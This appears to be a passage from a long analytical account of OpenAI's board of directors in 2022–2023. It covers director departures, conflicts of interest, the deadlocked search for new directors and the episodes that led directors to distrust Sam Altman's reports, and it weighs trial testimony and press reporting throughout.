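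One reason to discount her testimony is that she had originally been a plaintiff alongside Musk, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. In her favour, she voted in 2023 to approve Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which Musk later described as the moment the other founders "stole the charity". Whatever she told him, his later comment suggests that she did not vote the way he would have wanted.

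### Will Hurd

Hurd announced at the end of June that he was running for the Republican presidential nomination. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) reported on 13 July that he had left the board, the third director to do so that year. Loeber dates the resignation to the same day, though Hurd may have stepped down slightly earlier. Hurd gave the campaign as his reason, and no competing account has emerged.

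American charities may not take part in election campaigns, but their directors may run for office in a personal capacity. The rule therefore did not force Hurd to leave the board, though a reader who commented on Loeber's timeline argued that it did. Still, a presidential candidate on the board would have been a constant risk for a nonprofit that needed the goodwill of both parties. Hurd dropped out of the race in October and did not return to OpenAI.

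### Rival laboratories and the directors who stayed

A director has a conflict of interest when another loyalty or financial stake could affect their judgement, even if they never act on it. OpenAI's directors saw confidential information about its research, products and deals. A competitor would have valued knowing when OpenAI planned to release a model, or which researchers were unhappy. A director with a conflict could leak such information or vote for whatever helped the other company.

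OpenAI was unusually exposed to conflicts of interest because it had recruited its directors from the small group of people who were funding and building advanced AI. Between 2021 and 2023, three of its directors became connected to competing laboratories. Karnofsky's wife helped found Anthropic, Hoffman co-founded Inflection, and Musk, who was close to the director Shivon Zilis, started xAI. All three conflicts arose after the directors had joined the board.

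Neither the 2016 bylaws nor the 2019 rules on financial stakes covered a director with an interest in a competitor, so whether such a director had to leave depended on judgement and pressure. Fortune (2023) described overlapping roles like Hoffman's as contrary to good governance but legal, saying that the US ban on competitors sharing directors, in section 8 of the Clayton Act, applied only to publicly traded companies. The ban actually depends on the companies' size and competing sales. But it would have been hard to apply to Hoffman, because Inflection had no chatbot on the market when he announced his departure.

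D'Angelo's case is the obvious test of whether the board treated conflicts of interest consistently. In February 2023, a month before Hoffman's announcement, he unveiled Poe, an AI chat service run by Quora, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*. Loeber described Poe as partly built on OpenAI's technology and partly in competition with it. He argued that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe, since Hoffman had left over less direct conflicts.

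Hoffman said publicly that he left because he had backed companies that bought from OpenAI. By that standard D'Angelo, who kept his seat, had a greater conflict of interest, because he ran such a company himself. His conflict looks smaller when Quora is compared with Inflection. Quora's Poe competed with ChatGPT for users, but it relied on models that other companies had trained, whereas Inflection was developing its own. A board could reasonably have excluded only directors with ties to rival laboratories, but if OpenAI's board had such a rule, it never published it.

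Loeber also objected to Toner and McCauley both serving on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation funded largely by Open Philanthropy. He thought this made them likely to vote together, and saw a hint of a corporate conflict in Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic. This objection is much weaker. The centre sold nothing that competed with OpenAI, and directors do not have a conflict of interest merely because they share a view about AI risk, particularly at a nonprofit whose stated mission concerns that risk.

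Altman and Brockman had outside interests too. Both held a financial interest in Helion, a nuclear fusion company from which OpenAI considered buying energy. According to Zilis, who had misgivings about the deal, they disclosed this interest to the board and did not vote. Abstaining works well for a single contract, but it would not have worked for Hoffman or Zilis, because almost everything OpenAI's board discussed was of interest to a competing laboratory.

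### The six who remained

The board lost most of its experience of large companies when Hoffman left. He had co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. Semafor argued that he had seen nearly everything a company like OpenAI might encounter, including disputes among managers, and that a director with an apparent conflict of interest can be better than an inexperienced one. An unnamed venture capitalist said in *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a Forbes article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, that the board lacked much traditional governance after he left.

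That complaint can be overstated, since D'Angelo had run Quora for years and had been a senior executive at Facebook, and McCauley was an entrepreneur. But Zilis had worked in venture capital and Hurd was a managing director at the investment bank Allen & Company, so they and Hoffman, the third director to leave, all had some professional experience of investors and how they react. Of the independent directors who stayed, only D'Angelo had a comparable background.

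The board also lost much of its public standing when these directors left. Hoffman was famous in Silicon Valley, and Hurd, a former CIA officer, was well known in Washington. Loeber's readers had to ask who Toner and McCauley, who both stayed, were. Toner worked in the narrower field of AI policy.

Closeness to Altman is harder to judge. Zilis considered him a friend, and after the firing she texted him, "I care about you as a person first and foremost". Hoffman had supported OpenAI from the beginning. Semafor suggested that he might have had enough stature to stop the removal, and Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had still been a director. But Zilis also testified that several incidents during her time on the board had made her doubt Altman's candour, and Hoffman had a grievance of his own, if Semafor's sources are right.

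## Why the empty seats were never filled

OpenAI's directors argued for months in 2023 over who should replace three directors who had left, but never elected anyone. They vetted four people for one of the empty seats before the search stalled. Both sides had reason to care a great deal about that seat because the six remaining directors could split evenly. A seventh could then have decided who got the other seats and whether Altman kept his job.

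### The search

Four days after OpenAI announced the firing, Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the board's deliberations, that the remaining directors had vetted four candidates for a single position and could not agree on any of them. They wrote that the stalemate hardened the divide separating Altman and Brockman from the other directors. They did not name the candidates or report who had proposed them, what anyone objected to, or whether any candidate came close to an offer.

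A longer New York Times article from December 2023, reprinted in the Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, dated the clash with Altman over the open seats to "recent months". It also reported that some directors worried that ChatGPT's success was at odds with building AI safely. But neither article reports that these directors wanted an AI safety specialist and Altman wanted a businessperson.

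The talks after the firing give a better idea of what each side wanted, because the same people had to agree on new directors within days. According to the December article, the board wanted people who could control Altman. His camp suggested Penny Pritzker, a commerce secretary under Barack Obama, and Diane Greene, who founded the software company VMware. The directors encouraged choosing Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and D'Angelo proposed Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Nothing connects these names with the four candidates from the earlier search.

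Both sides therefore proposed people with experience in business or government, and none of the four was known for work on AI safety. By that point the independent directors seem to have cared more about whether a new director would stand up to Altman than about technical expertise. They were also bargaining while the company was at risk of collapse, so they may have settled for less than they had wanted in the summer.

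Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote the 2025 Altman biography *The Optimist*, thinks the argument began earlier. "There was a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board," she said on a podcast, according to *The Optimist's Gambit*, an article from the podcast network TWiT. The article adds that Altman often rejected candidates while proposing his friends. TWiT labels the article "AI-created, human-edited", so the quotation is safer to rely on than the paraphrase.

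Hagey's "year-long" is a little puzzling, because Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd were all still directors in November 2022, a year before the firing. Either the directors were arguing about the board's membership before anyone left, or Hagey was rounding up from the eight to ten months between Hoffman's departure and the firing.

### Counting the votes

Removing a director in writing probably still required a majority of the whole board in 2023. The four who signed in November were the three independent directors and Sutskever. The table shows whether those four would have formed a majority at each point in the year.

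| Directors | Period in 2023 | Majority | Were the four enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Until Hoffman left, by early March | 5 | No, one short |
| 8 | Until Zilis left on 23 March | 5 | No, one short |
| 7 | Until Hurd left, by 13 July | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | Until the firing | 4 | Yes |

The number of votes needed for a majority fell to four when Zilis resigned in March. It stayed at four when Hurd left in July, since a majority of either seven or six members is four.

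Hurd's departure mattered more for appointments because it left six directors, who could tie even if everyone voted. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed a candidate and the three independent directors did not, the candidate would fail with all six voting, since election took a majority of those present at a meeting or of all the members in writing. Being chairman gave Brockman no extra vote. One side could have won 3–2 if someone on the other side had missed a meeting, but every director was entitled to notice and could make sure to attend.

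If the six had compromised on a seventh director who turned out to favour Altman, his side would have had four votes out of seven. That would have been enough to remove an independent director without a meeting, or to elect an eighth director of its choice. With five votes out of eight, it could then have elected a ninth. A seventh director who favoured the independents would have given them the same powers, and they could have removed Altman without Sutskever's help.

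The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a similar argument in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted the day after Altman's return was agreed. Gwern argued that if Altman had pushed out Toner, whoever replaced her would have helped him fill the next vacancy, and so on until he had "a full, perpetual board majority". According to Gwern, the directors all knew this, which was why they had been unable to agree on anyone for the empty seats. The vote count behind this argument is sound, but Gwern was guessing at what the directors were thinking.

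The directors could have tried filling two seats at once, with each side choosing one person. That would have kept the sides level at four each, so agreeing on who should fill the ninth seat would have been just as hard. But removing Altman would then have required five votes instead of four.

All of this assumes that Sutskever would have voted with Altman on new directors. In sworn testimony from October 2025, excerpted in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. If he had sided with the independent directors on appointments, they would have had four votes from late March onwards, enough to fill every empty seat over the objections of Altman and Brockman.

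Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo most likely didn't elect a new director with Sutskever's vote because they did not know he might support them. Sutskever testified that before he spoke to Toner about Altman's management, he had dealt with her "not too frequently" in 2023, and he had not dealt with McCauley frequently either. By the time the four learned that they agreed, electing a new director would have shown Altman that Sutskever had changed sides.

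It's also possible that the board never held a vote. Metz and colleagues reported that the directors failed to agree, not that they tied, and put only Altman and Brockman on one side of the divide. If Sutskever was already on the other side, the split was 4–2 and a tie can't explain the deadlock. The directors may have been used to choosing new members by consensus, and outvoting the chief executive on a new director would have meant admitting that the board had factions.

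### Who was holding up the search

One explanation is that Altman stalled because a small, divided board suited him. He could run OpenAI day to day with few board votes, so a deadlock hindered him less than it hindered the people trying to supervise him. The departures had also cut the share of directors who did not work at OpenAI from two-thirds to half.

Hagey's account, at least as TWiT summarised it, supports this explanation. So does Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), which reported that the directors had spent months considering Altman's "strategic maneuvering". Bloomberg's sources were people familiar with the board's thinking, so its report gives the directors' side. But Altman's attempt in October to have Toner removed shows that he cared who was on the board and was willing to act on it.

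Altman passed up better opportunities to fill the seats, which weakens this explanation. The blogger Zvi argued in *OpenAI #12* that five of the original nine directors were loyal to Altman even without Sutskever. He must have meant Altman himself, Brockman, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd. With those votes, Altman could have elected a friendly successor before each ally left. Zvi called his failure to do so a "truly epic level of incompetence".

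Zvi gave no evidence about the loyalties of each director, and the three who left may have been less loyal to Altman than he assumed. But the argument also holds with a more cautious count. Between late March and July, Altman, Brockman, Hurd and Sutskever made up four of the seven directors. If Altman believed the other three would support him, then for more than three months he had reason to think he could appoint new directors. Somebody scheming to control the board would probably have done so. Leaving the seats empty also reduced the number of votes needed to remove him.

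The seats may have stayed empty because Altman wasn't paying much attention to them. He spent part of 2023 on a 21-city world tour.

The other explanation is that the independent directors rejected anyone Altman suggested because he had suggested them. They had a motive. If the seventh director could decide every later appointment, it made sense to be suspicious of any candidate Altman proposed, however impressive.

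If most of Altman's candidates were his friends, though, turning them down was reasonable. A board that exists partly to supervise the chief executive should not let him fill it with people who owe him something. Showing that the independent directors rejected people reflexively would take an example of a candidate with no real ties to Altman whom they refused after he proposed them.

Among the names in the December article, Pritzker and Greene come closest to supporting the idea that a suggestion from Altman was enough to rule a candidate out. Altman's camp proposed them and the two sides did not agree on them, whereas Altman accepted Taylor and Summers, whom the other side had favoured. But the article does not report who objected to Pritzker and Greene, or why. The directors had fired Altman for a lack of candour only days before, so they had more reason to distrust his suggestions than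 during the original search. Altman was trying to get his job back and had reason to be flexible.

The quick agreement on Taylor and Summers suggests that a lack of suitable people did not cause the summer's deadlock. According to the Star-Advertiser, Taylor "quickly won everyone's approval", and Altman liked the idea of Summers. Earlier in the year, leaving a seat empty had done little immediate harm to either side, so each could keep holding out for somebody it trusted.

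Both explanations can be partly true. If Altman proposed friends, the independent directors would have become more suspicious of his next suggestion, and he would have had more reason to think they were blocking him on principle. Altman looks somewhat more responsible on the available evidence, mainly because of Hagey's reporting, but the evidence does not establish that he wanted the seats to stay empty.

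### Would nine directors have fired Altman?

The best evidence for Loeber's view that the departures made the firing more likely is Sutskever's deposition. OpenAI's lawyer read him a sentence from a 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey, which said Sutskever had been waiting for board dynamics that would allow Altman's replacement. He confirmed it and explained that he had been waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He said this majority came about through "a sequence of rapid departures" and that removing Altman "was not feasible" before then.

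This is good evidence of what Sutskever believed, but he could not remember who had left or why, and he did not claim to have asked any of them for their views. The departures also cannot be the whole explanation, because four votes were enough from 23 March and the four directors did not sign until almost eight months later. The executives' complaints and the dispute over Toner's paper came in between.

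At least two of the seats also had to stay empty for four votes to be enough to fire Altman. Four would still have been a majority on a board of seven, but with two replacements the board would have had eight members and the four directors would have needed a fifth vote. Filling the single seat for which the directors vetted candidates would not by itself have protected Altman, unless the new director's vote allowed him to change the rest of the board first.

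If all nine had stayed, the four would have needed only one more vote to fire Altman, from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd, so it is less clear that the departures were decisive. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three had a one-in-five chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agreed would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. At one in ten each, it would be about 27%. In practice their decisions would not have been independent. If Hoffman had firmly opposed the firing, for example, the other two would probably have been harder to persuade.

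Zilis was probably the most likely fifth vote. Robertson and colleagues reported that she testified at the trial that the first concern about Altman she raised internally was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT without telling the board. Looking back, she was troubled that the directors who voted to remove him had been "expelled", and even more troubled that the public never learned what the law firm's investigation found.

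But she was giving evidence for Musk, and in November 2023 she sounded more like a worried friend. She wrote "I have no idea what's going on" in a text to Altman after the firing. She might well have wanted to hear his side before signing anything. Her signature would also have been a liability, because Altman could have told the staff that Musk was behind the whole thing.

Hoffman's vote is harder to predict. As a Microsoft director, he would have known how badly OpenAI's largest investor would take a surprise. How he felt after leaving is a poor guide to how he would have voted, because any grievance about being forced out would not have existed if he had kept his seat.

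There is even less evidence about Hurd. In September 2023 his presidential campaign published a plan for strict regulation of civilian AI, so he took the technology's risks seriously, but it is hard to infer from this whether he would have fired a chief executive over doubts about the executive's honesty.

Asking another director for support would also have been risky, because the four directors who fired Altman feared that he would organise against them if he heard about their plans. On a board of nine, they would have needed at least one more vote, and a director who refused could have warned Altman. On the board of six, the four already had a majority, and the only other directors were Altman and Brockman.

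A larger board would probably not have acted sooner. ChatGPT was released while Zilis, Hoffman and Hurd were all directors, and Zilis testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the release. If she is right, even the directors closest to Altman were prepared to criticise him, but the board did not remove him then.

Metz and colleagues reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the researchers who left to found Anthropic had first tried to get the board to push Altman out in 2021 and had failed. Anthropic denied any attempt to "oust" him. If the attempt did happen, the directors who turned the researchers down included Hoffman and Zilis, but also D'Angelo and McCauley, who both signed his removal two years later. In that case, the attempt can't have failed only because Altman had more allies on the board at the time.

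A larger board might have acted later and more carefully. Sutskever testified that the process in 2023 "was rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. With his experience, Hoffman might have pressed the others to question Altman first or prepare Microsoft for the news. Either step would have given Altman time to rally support, so if all nine directors had stayed, he would most likely have remained chief executive, perhaps with a warning or closer supervision.

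## What the directors were told, and how they found out the rest

By the time the search for new directors stalled, several directors had reasons to doubt what Altman told them about OpenAI. Between November 2022 and autumn 2023, they learned of four important matters through Twitter posts, safety paperwork, an employee and a chance discovery about a venture fund, rather than from Altman. Altman did disclose his interest in a fifth matter, a proposed deal with the fusion company Helion, but a director was still uneasy.

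### How a part-time board gets its information

David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors oversee its managers but do not run it themselves, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He said that selecting and evaluating the chief executive was one of a board's most important jobs, and that it would be unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume that their version of the facts was true. His testimony is therefore useful on what a board should expect of a chief executive, but not on whether Altman fell short of it.

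OpenAI's directors had four main sources of information. They could question Altman at board meetings, which he attended as both chief executive and director. Management gave them reports on products, money and safety during and between meetings. The third source was the decisions and paperwork of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. The DSB was separate from the board of directors, who learned of its decisions only if they asked or someone told them. The directors also had informal contact with staff and could read the news.

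Altman had a lot of influence over the first three, and employees who disagreed with his account had an obvious reason not to say so in front of him. Informal contact avoided that problem, but depended on a director meeting the right employee at the right time.

Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and as full-time executives they probably knew about most major releases. When witnesses say "the board" did not know something, they generally mean the directors who worked elsewhere. Brockman or Sutskever could have told them, although keeping the board informed was mainly the chief executive's responsibility.

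### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without warning Toner. She testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, Robertson and colleagues reported. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she had given the same account on The TED AI Show, two years before she testified. Zilis supported her account at the trial, testifying that the release had happened "without any semblance of board communication".

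Local News Matters (2026) reports that Toner testified about the release of "ChatGPT-4", which confuses ChatGPT with GPT-4, a more capable model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Toner must have meant the original ChatGPT, because the directors were already discussing safety approvals for GPT-4 that winter.

OpenAI's managers did not warn the directors before releasing ChatGPT, but given what the managers knew at the time, this was a much smaller lapse than it appears now. Staff described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview of an existing model, and few people expected it to gain a million users within five days. Boards do not normally approve every demonstration a technology company puts online.

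This defence does not fully answer the complaint. Offering a free chatbot to the public was a bigger step than letting software developers use the underlying model, particularly for an organisation whose mission concerned the safe development of AI. Management could also have told the directors in a short email, even as late as the day of the launch.

Toner was not surprised that nobody had told her. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she testified, according to Robertson and colleagues, which suggests that the board had been poorly informed since before ChatGPT. She said this made her believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

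Advance notice would probably not have changed the launch, since the directors had no obvious reason to block a research preview and nobody has said they would have tried. The episode mattered more because it showed that the board had no reliable way of hearing about releases. After the complaints that Zilis described, the directors could have addressed this with a written rule on what management had to report in advance. The rule would also have made later omissions easier to judge, because everyone would have known what Altman was supposed to tell the board.

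### The GPT-4 approvals

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. This account comes from an excerpt of Keach Hagey's book on Altman, which the education company DeepLearning.AI summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, said Toner asked for the documentation and discovered that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Hagey's and Farrow's accounts may both rest largely on Toner's recollection, so the DSB's records from that winter would be better evidence than another retelling.

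Altman generally attributes the directors' complaints to misunderstandings, and this may have been one. A subordinate might have told him that all three reviews were finished, or he might have confused a review that was going well with a formal approval. Or he may have known that two approvals were missing. The published accounts establish at most that his statement was wrong, not why he made it.

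This was a more serious problem for oversight than ChatGPT, where management had failed to volunteer information. With GPT-4, the directors were told that the safety panel had approved three enhancements, when it had approved only one. They had good reason to rely on that assurance, because the panel existed so that part-time directors would not have to examine each feature themselves. If Toner had not asked for the paperwork, the board would have gone on believing it.

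The practical harm is less clear because the accounts do not establish whether the panel examined the features before launch. A false report of approval would be much worse if OpenAI released them without review.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's public release and without the DSB's approval. According to Windows Central's summary of Hagey's reporting, an independent director heard about the test from an employee, not from management, after a board meeting that Altman had attended. Local News Matters reported that Toner also said in her deposition that she learned Microsoft had released a version without the panel's approval.

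Microsoft ran the test, so the primary failure was Microsoft's. Altman's part in it depends on what he knew and when. Zvi wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, but DeepLearning.AI's summary supports only the weaker claim that he failed to tell the directors about it. If Altman knew about the breach at the time of that meeting, he left out something the directors needed to hear. If he did not, an employee knew about a breach of OpenAI's main safety agreement with its largest investor before the chief executive did, which would be a different kind of management failure.

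Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, and the nonprofit's board had no authority over Microsoft's staff. The DSB was supposed to give OpenAI a say before Microsoft released a new model to users. Although the test that bypassed the DSB ran in only one country, it showed that this safeguard relied on Microsoft's cooperation, a weakness the directors could not fix without knowing about it.

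Toner saw some value in the safeguard. She testified that the panel's procedures became "less slapdash" over time, and that testing models for safety was hard because making them was "more like alchemy than chemistry". But she was still worried about the panel's "fragility" when she gave her deposition, well after leaving the board. In autumn 2023, there was another dispute over whether a model needed the panel's review, this one about GPT-4 Turbo.

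### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund was a $175 million venture fund that invested in young AI companies. It carried OpenAI's name, but Altman legally owned it. In the summer of 2023, a director learned by chance that something was wrong with how the fund handled its money, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, another summary of Hagey's excerpt. The problem, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, was that OpenAI's own investors would not receive any of the fund's profits.

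The directors then took months to find out that Altman owned the fund. Al-Sibai attributes the delay to "obfuscation", but a summary of someone else's book excerpt is weak evidence that anyone delayed on purpose. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said publicly that year that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund. Altman had given up control of it the month before.

Altman answered this complaint in more detail than the others. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he testified that he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had "temporarily held the gp position", or general partner, the person or company that runs a venture fund and chooses its investments. He said he took the role because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and giving it to a colleague who had some would have had "adverse tax consequences".

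General partners usually earn fees and a share of the profits. If Altman took neither, the complaint that he secretly enriched himself is wrong. His tax explanation plausibly accounts for why he was chosen over another executive, but not for why the directors had to discover the arrangement themselves. An unpaid role adopted for tax reasons should have been easy to disclose, and a one-page note on who owned the fund and who received its profits would have answered most of the directors' questions.

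The word "temporarily" may also be misleading, because Altman still controlled the fund in April 2024, at least seven months after the summer when a director first came across the problem.

Even if Altman made no money from owning a fund that invested in other startups, the board needed to know about it to decide whether OpenAI's 2019 rules on directors' stakes in the capped-profit company applied. The fund was not obviously a stake in OpenAI, so Altman may have complied with the rules as written.

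When Reid Hoffman left the board that spring, he gave his firm's investments in OpenAI's customers as the reason. The Startup Fund also backed companies that built products with OpenAI's models, which made for an awkward comparison. Hoffman's firm invested to make a profit, whereas Altman says he had no financial interest in the fund, so the two conflicts were not equal. But the directors could not make that distinction until they knew who owned the fund. Even an unpaid general partner can do founders a favour by choosing their companies, and a board might reasonably want to know who had that power.

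### Helion

Zilis's concern about Helion is different, because she did not testify that anyone hid anything from the board. The proposed energy agreement was large, and Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale. Altman had a significant stake in Helion and had chaired its board, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Altman and Brockman, who had also invested, disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis nevertheless testified that the proposal was "super out of left field" and unlike the other deals the board had considered. She called it a "major bet on a speculative technology" and said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. Altman told the court that he recused himself from deals involving companies he had invested in and let the boards involved decide.

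On the evidence available, Altman did what a director with a conflict of interest should do. The other directors knew about the conflict, and they could ask for independent advice on the price and the technology and vote no. Zilis objected mainly to the merits of the deal. OpenAI expected to need enormous amounts of electricity, so an early agreement with a risky supplier was not absurd, although a board could reasonably have rejected it.

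Recusal has limits when the person recused is the chief executive. Altman could not vote for the deal, but the employees who would normally compare Helion with other suppliers all ultimately worked for him. They might have favoured it without being told to, because they knew he had invested. Nothing in Zilis's reported testimony shows that this happened. A board worried about it would need analysis from someone outside Altman's chain of command, which part-time directors have to make a special effort to get.

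Helion therefore adds little to the case that Altman withheld information. If anything, it slightly weakens that case, because he disclosed a conflict of interest that might have led Helion, a company he had invested in, to lose a major customer.

### Why the directors stopped believing him

Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", not any one action, led to the firing. In the 2024 interview, she said the pattern took so long to matter because Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" of why something was not a big deal or why people had misinterpreted it, Hetzner reported. After years of this, she said, the four directors who fired him concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

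Toner was speaking for three other people, so McCauley's separate testimony is valuable. When McCauley joined the board, she was "cautiously optimistic" about a structure that she thought could resist pressure from investors. She testified that this structure required OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed. By 2023, the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including complaints from senior executives, resistance to oversight and lies. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour, according to The Mendocino Voice, and said the directors seriously doubted whether they could believe what he told them.

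McCauley also said the board was hearing that other people at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. She called this a "toxic culture of lying", according to Atkins (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. McCauley did not work at OpenAI, so her account of its culture is second-hand. But it is direct evidence of what the directors were hearing, and it suggests they had begun to doubt reports from Altman's subordinates too.

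Altman rejected this account. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to Wang. He said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not aware of some of the specific accusations. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so," the German broadcaster DW reported.

Each episode has a possible innocent explanation: ChatGPT seemed unimportant, somebody may have misinformed Altman about the approvals, Microsoft ran the India test, and the fund was a tax arrangement. The directors argued that several such explanations in a row are harder to believe than one. That reasoning is sound if the episodes were independent, but weaker if all four had the same innocent cause, such as an overstretched chief executive at a fast-growing company who was bad at keeping his board informed.

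If Altman was only overstretched, the board would still have had a problem, though perhaps one it could fix without firing him. Carelessness might explain missing emails about ChatGPT and India, but it is a less natural explanation for why the directors took months to find out who owned the fund, if Hagey's account is right.

How the directors found out probably worried them as well. They learned about the India test and the fund largely by luck, and they could not tell how much they had missed. If such matters had, say, a one-in-three chance of reaching them by accident, finding two would suggest about six in total, with four still undiscovered. The real odds are unknown, and two cases are too few for a proper estimate. But a director who reasoned this way would have worried more about what else the board had not heard than about the fund itself.

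A list of omissions can also make Altman seem less forthcoming than he was. He must have given the board many accurate reports, but nobody testified about those. Directors who had lost faith in him would naturally remember the omissions, and Musk's lawyers had good reason to ask about them.

### What distrust did to the board's oversight

A board that questions a chief executive's judgement can ask for his reasons and overrule him when necessary, but supervising him is much harder if the board does not believe his factual statements. Toner had checked one statement about three enhancements by requesting documents. Checking every important claim about products, safety, finances and outside interests this way would have been close to a full-time job, and the independent directors already had jobs elsewhere.

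The directors had options short of firing Altman. They could have asked the DSB to send its decisions straight to them, hired their own staff, or required every executive to declare outside interests in writing. Each measure would have reduced their reliance on Altman's word, whether he was dishonest or merely careless. But they would have needed help from employees whose careers depended on him. They would also have had to explain why they wanted the changes, and Altman would have learned how little they trusted him.

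McCauley testified that there were growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company, at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". As the models became more powerful, the directors would face more decisions that they could not evaluate without accurate information. The senior executives who worked with Altman every day were best placed to tell them whether his reports were accurate.

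## What senior executives told directors in private

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, put her complaints about Altman's management in writing more than a year before the directors fired him. By autumn 2023, she and Sutskever were raising them with directors. Until then, the independent directors had relied mostly on paperwork, what they learned by chance and what Altman told them. Murati had screenshots and could describe what it was like to work for him.

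### Murati's list of September 2022

Murati wrote her list on 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The list became public during Musk v. Altman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), an article for The Verge, reports that Murati apparently shared the list with Altman.

One complaint was about constant changes of direction. "Constant panic around our projects, people, goals, etc generates chaos and churn," she wrote. Managers talked about focus but tried to do everything fast, because they kept coming under pressure to change priorities and move people between projects.

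Murati also objected to hearing Altman's criticism from other people. Altman and the executive team disagreed about the importance of the applied AI team, which turned research into products. Murati wanted him to raise his concerns with her directly, and wrote that going through others "undermines the leadership of the company".

Murati's third complaint was about money. OpenAI's most frequently cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and by her account Altman's position was that "it didn't matter how we got to this number". The quotation is her wording of his view, so it is better evidence of how she understood him than of what he said.

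The target may have come from Microsoft. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft wanted $100 million in revenue from OpenAI before committing its next $10 billion. Negotiations over the $10 billion began in the summer of 2022, shortly before Murati wrote her list. If the filing is right, Altman was passing on a condition set by OpenAI's largest backer, which would help explain his insistence.

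Murati made a similar objection in text messages that year about Stability AI, a competitor that released its models openly. She told Sutskever and others that rushing out a model "at any cost" because Stability was about to release a similar one was "not in line at all with my motivations". She still supported releasing products, and in the same exchange argued for getting OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible.

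She asked Altman to "get informed" and to propose changes through official channels. She wrote that he often told her a person or team was failing, while also admitting that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. When he was unsure, she wanted him to come to her and set up detailed reviews until he understood the situation.

The passages Field quotes describe Altman as an impatient and poorly informed manager, but not as a liar. By the following autumn, Murati also doubted his honesty.

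### Brockman and the chain of command

Murati had a particular problem with Greg Brockman. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Brockman reported to her but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Brockman was also OpenAI's president and chaired its board, which supervised Altman, who in turn supervised Murati.

Brockman's seat on the board made ordinary management difficult. If Murati turned down something he wanted, he could ask Altman to overrule her, and Altman had good reason to stay on friendly terms with a director who could vote on whether he kept his job. She could not easily take the problem to the full board either, because both men sat on it.

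Co-founders often talk to each other outside formal reporting lines, and at most companies the president outranks the chief technology officer, so Brockman may have seen nothing odd in calling Altman. But Altman could have solved the problem by having Brockman report to him, or by sending him back to Murati each time. Instead, Altman let Brockman formally report to Murati but heard his appeals in private, which left her responsible for Brockman's work with little control over it.

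Brockman also took Altman's side in at least one dispute among the directors. Toner testified in her deposition that Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo should leave because his conflict of interest over Quora's Poe had grown too large. Toner was surprised, because the directors had already agreed that a conflict was excessive if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models, and Quora did not train any.

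When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason. He wrote that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo before going any further, and D'Angelo stayed on the board. Toner later concluded that Altman and Brockman had been "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who was supervising the company more actively.

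That is Toner's interpretation, and a customer on the board can cause confusion among staff. Murati and her colleagues may not have known about the emails. But the episode suggests that an executive who brought a complaint about Altman to a formal board meeting could not have counted on a neutral chairman.

### How the complaints reached the directors

Altman did not respond well to Murati's feedback, if Hagey's reporting is right. According to Zvi, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share the feedback with the board. A chief executive should not need his deputy to promise to keep her complaints from the people who supervise him, though Altman may have thought a third person would help the two of them get along.

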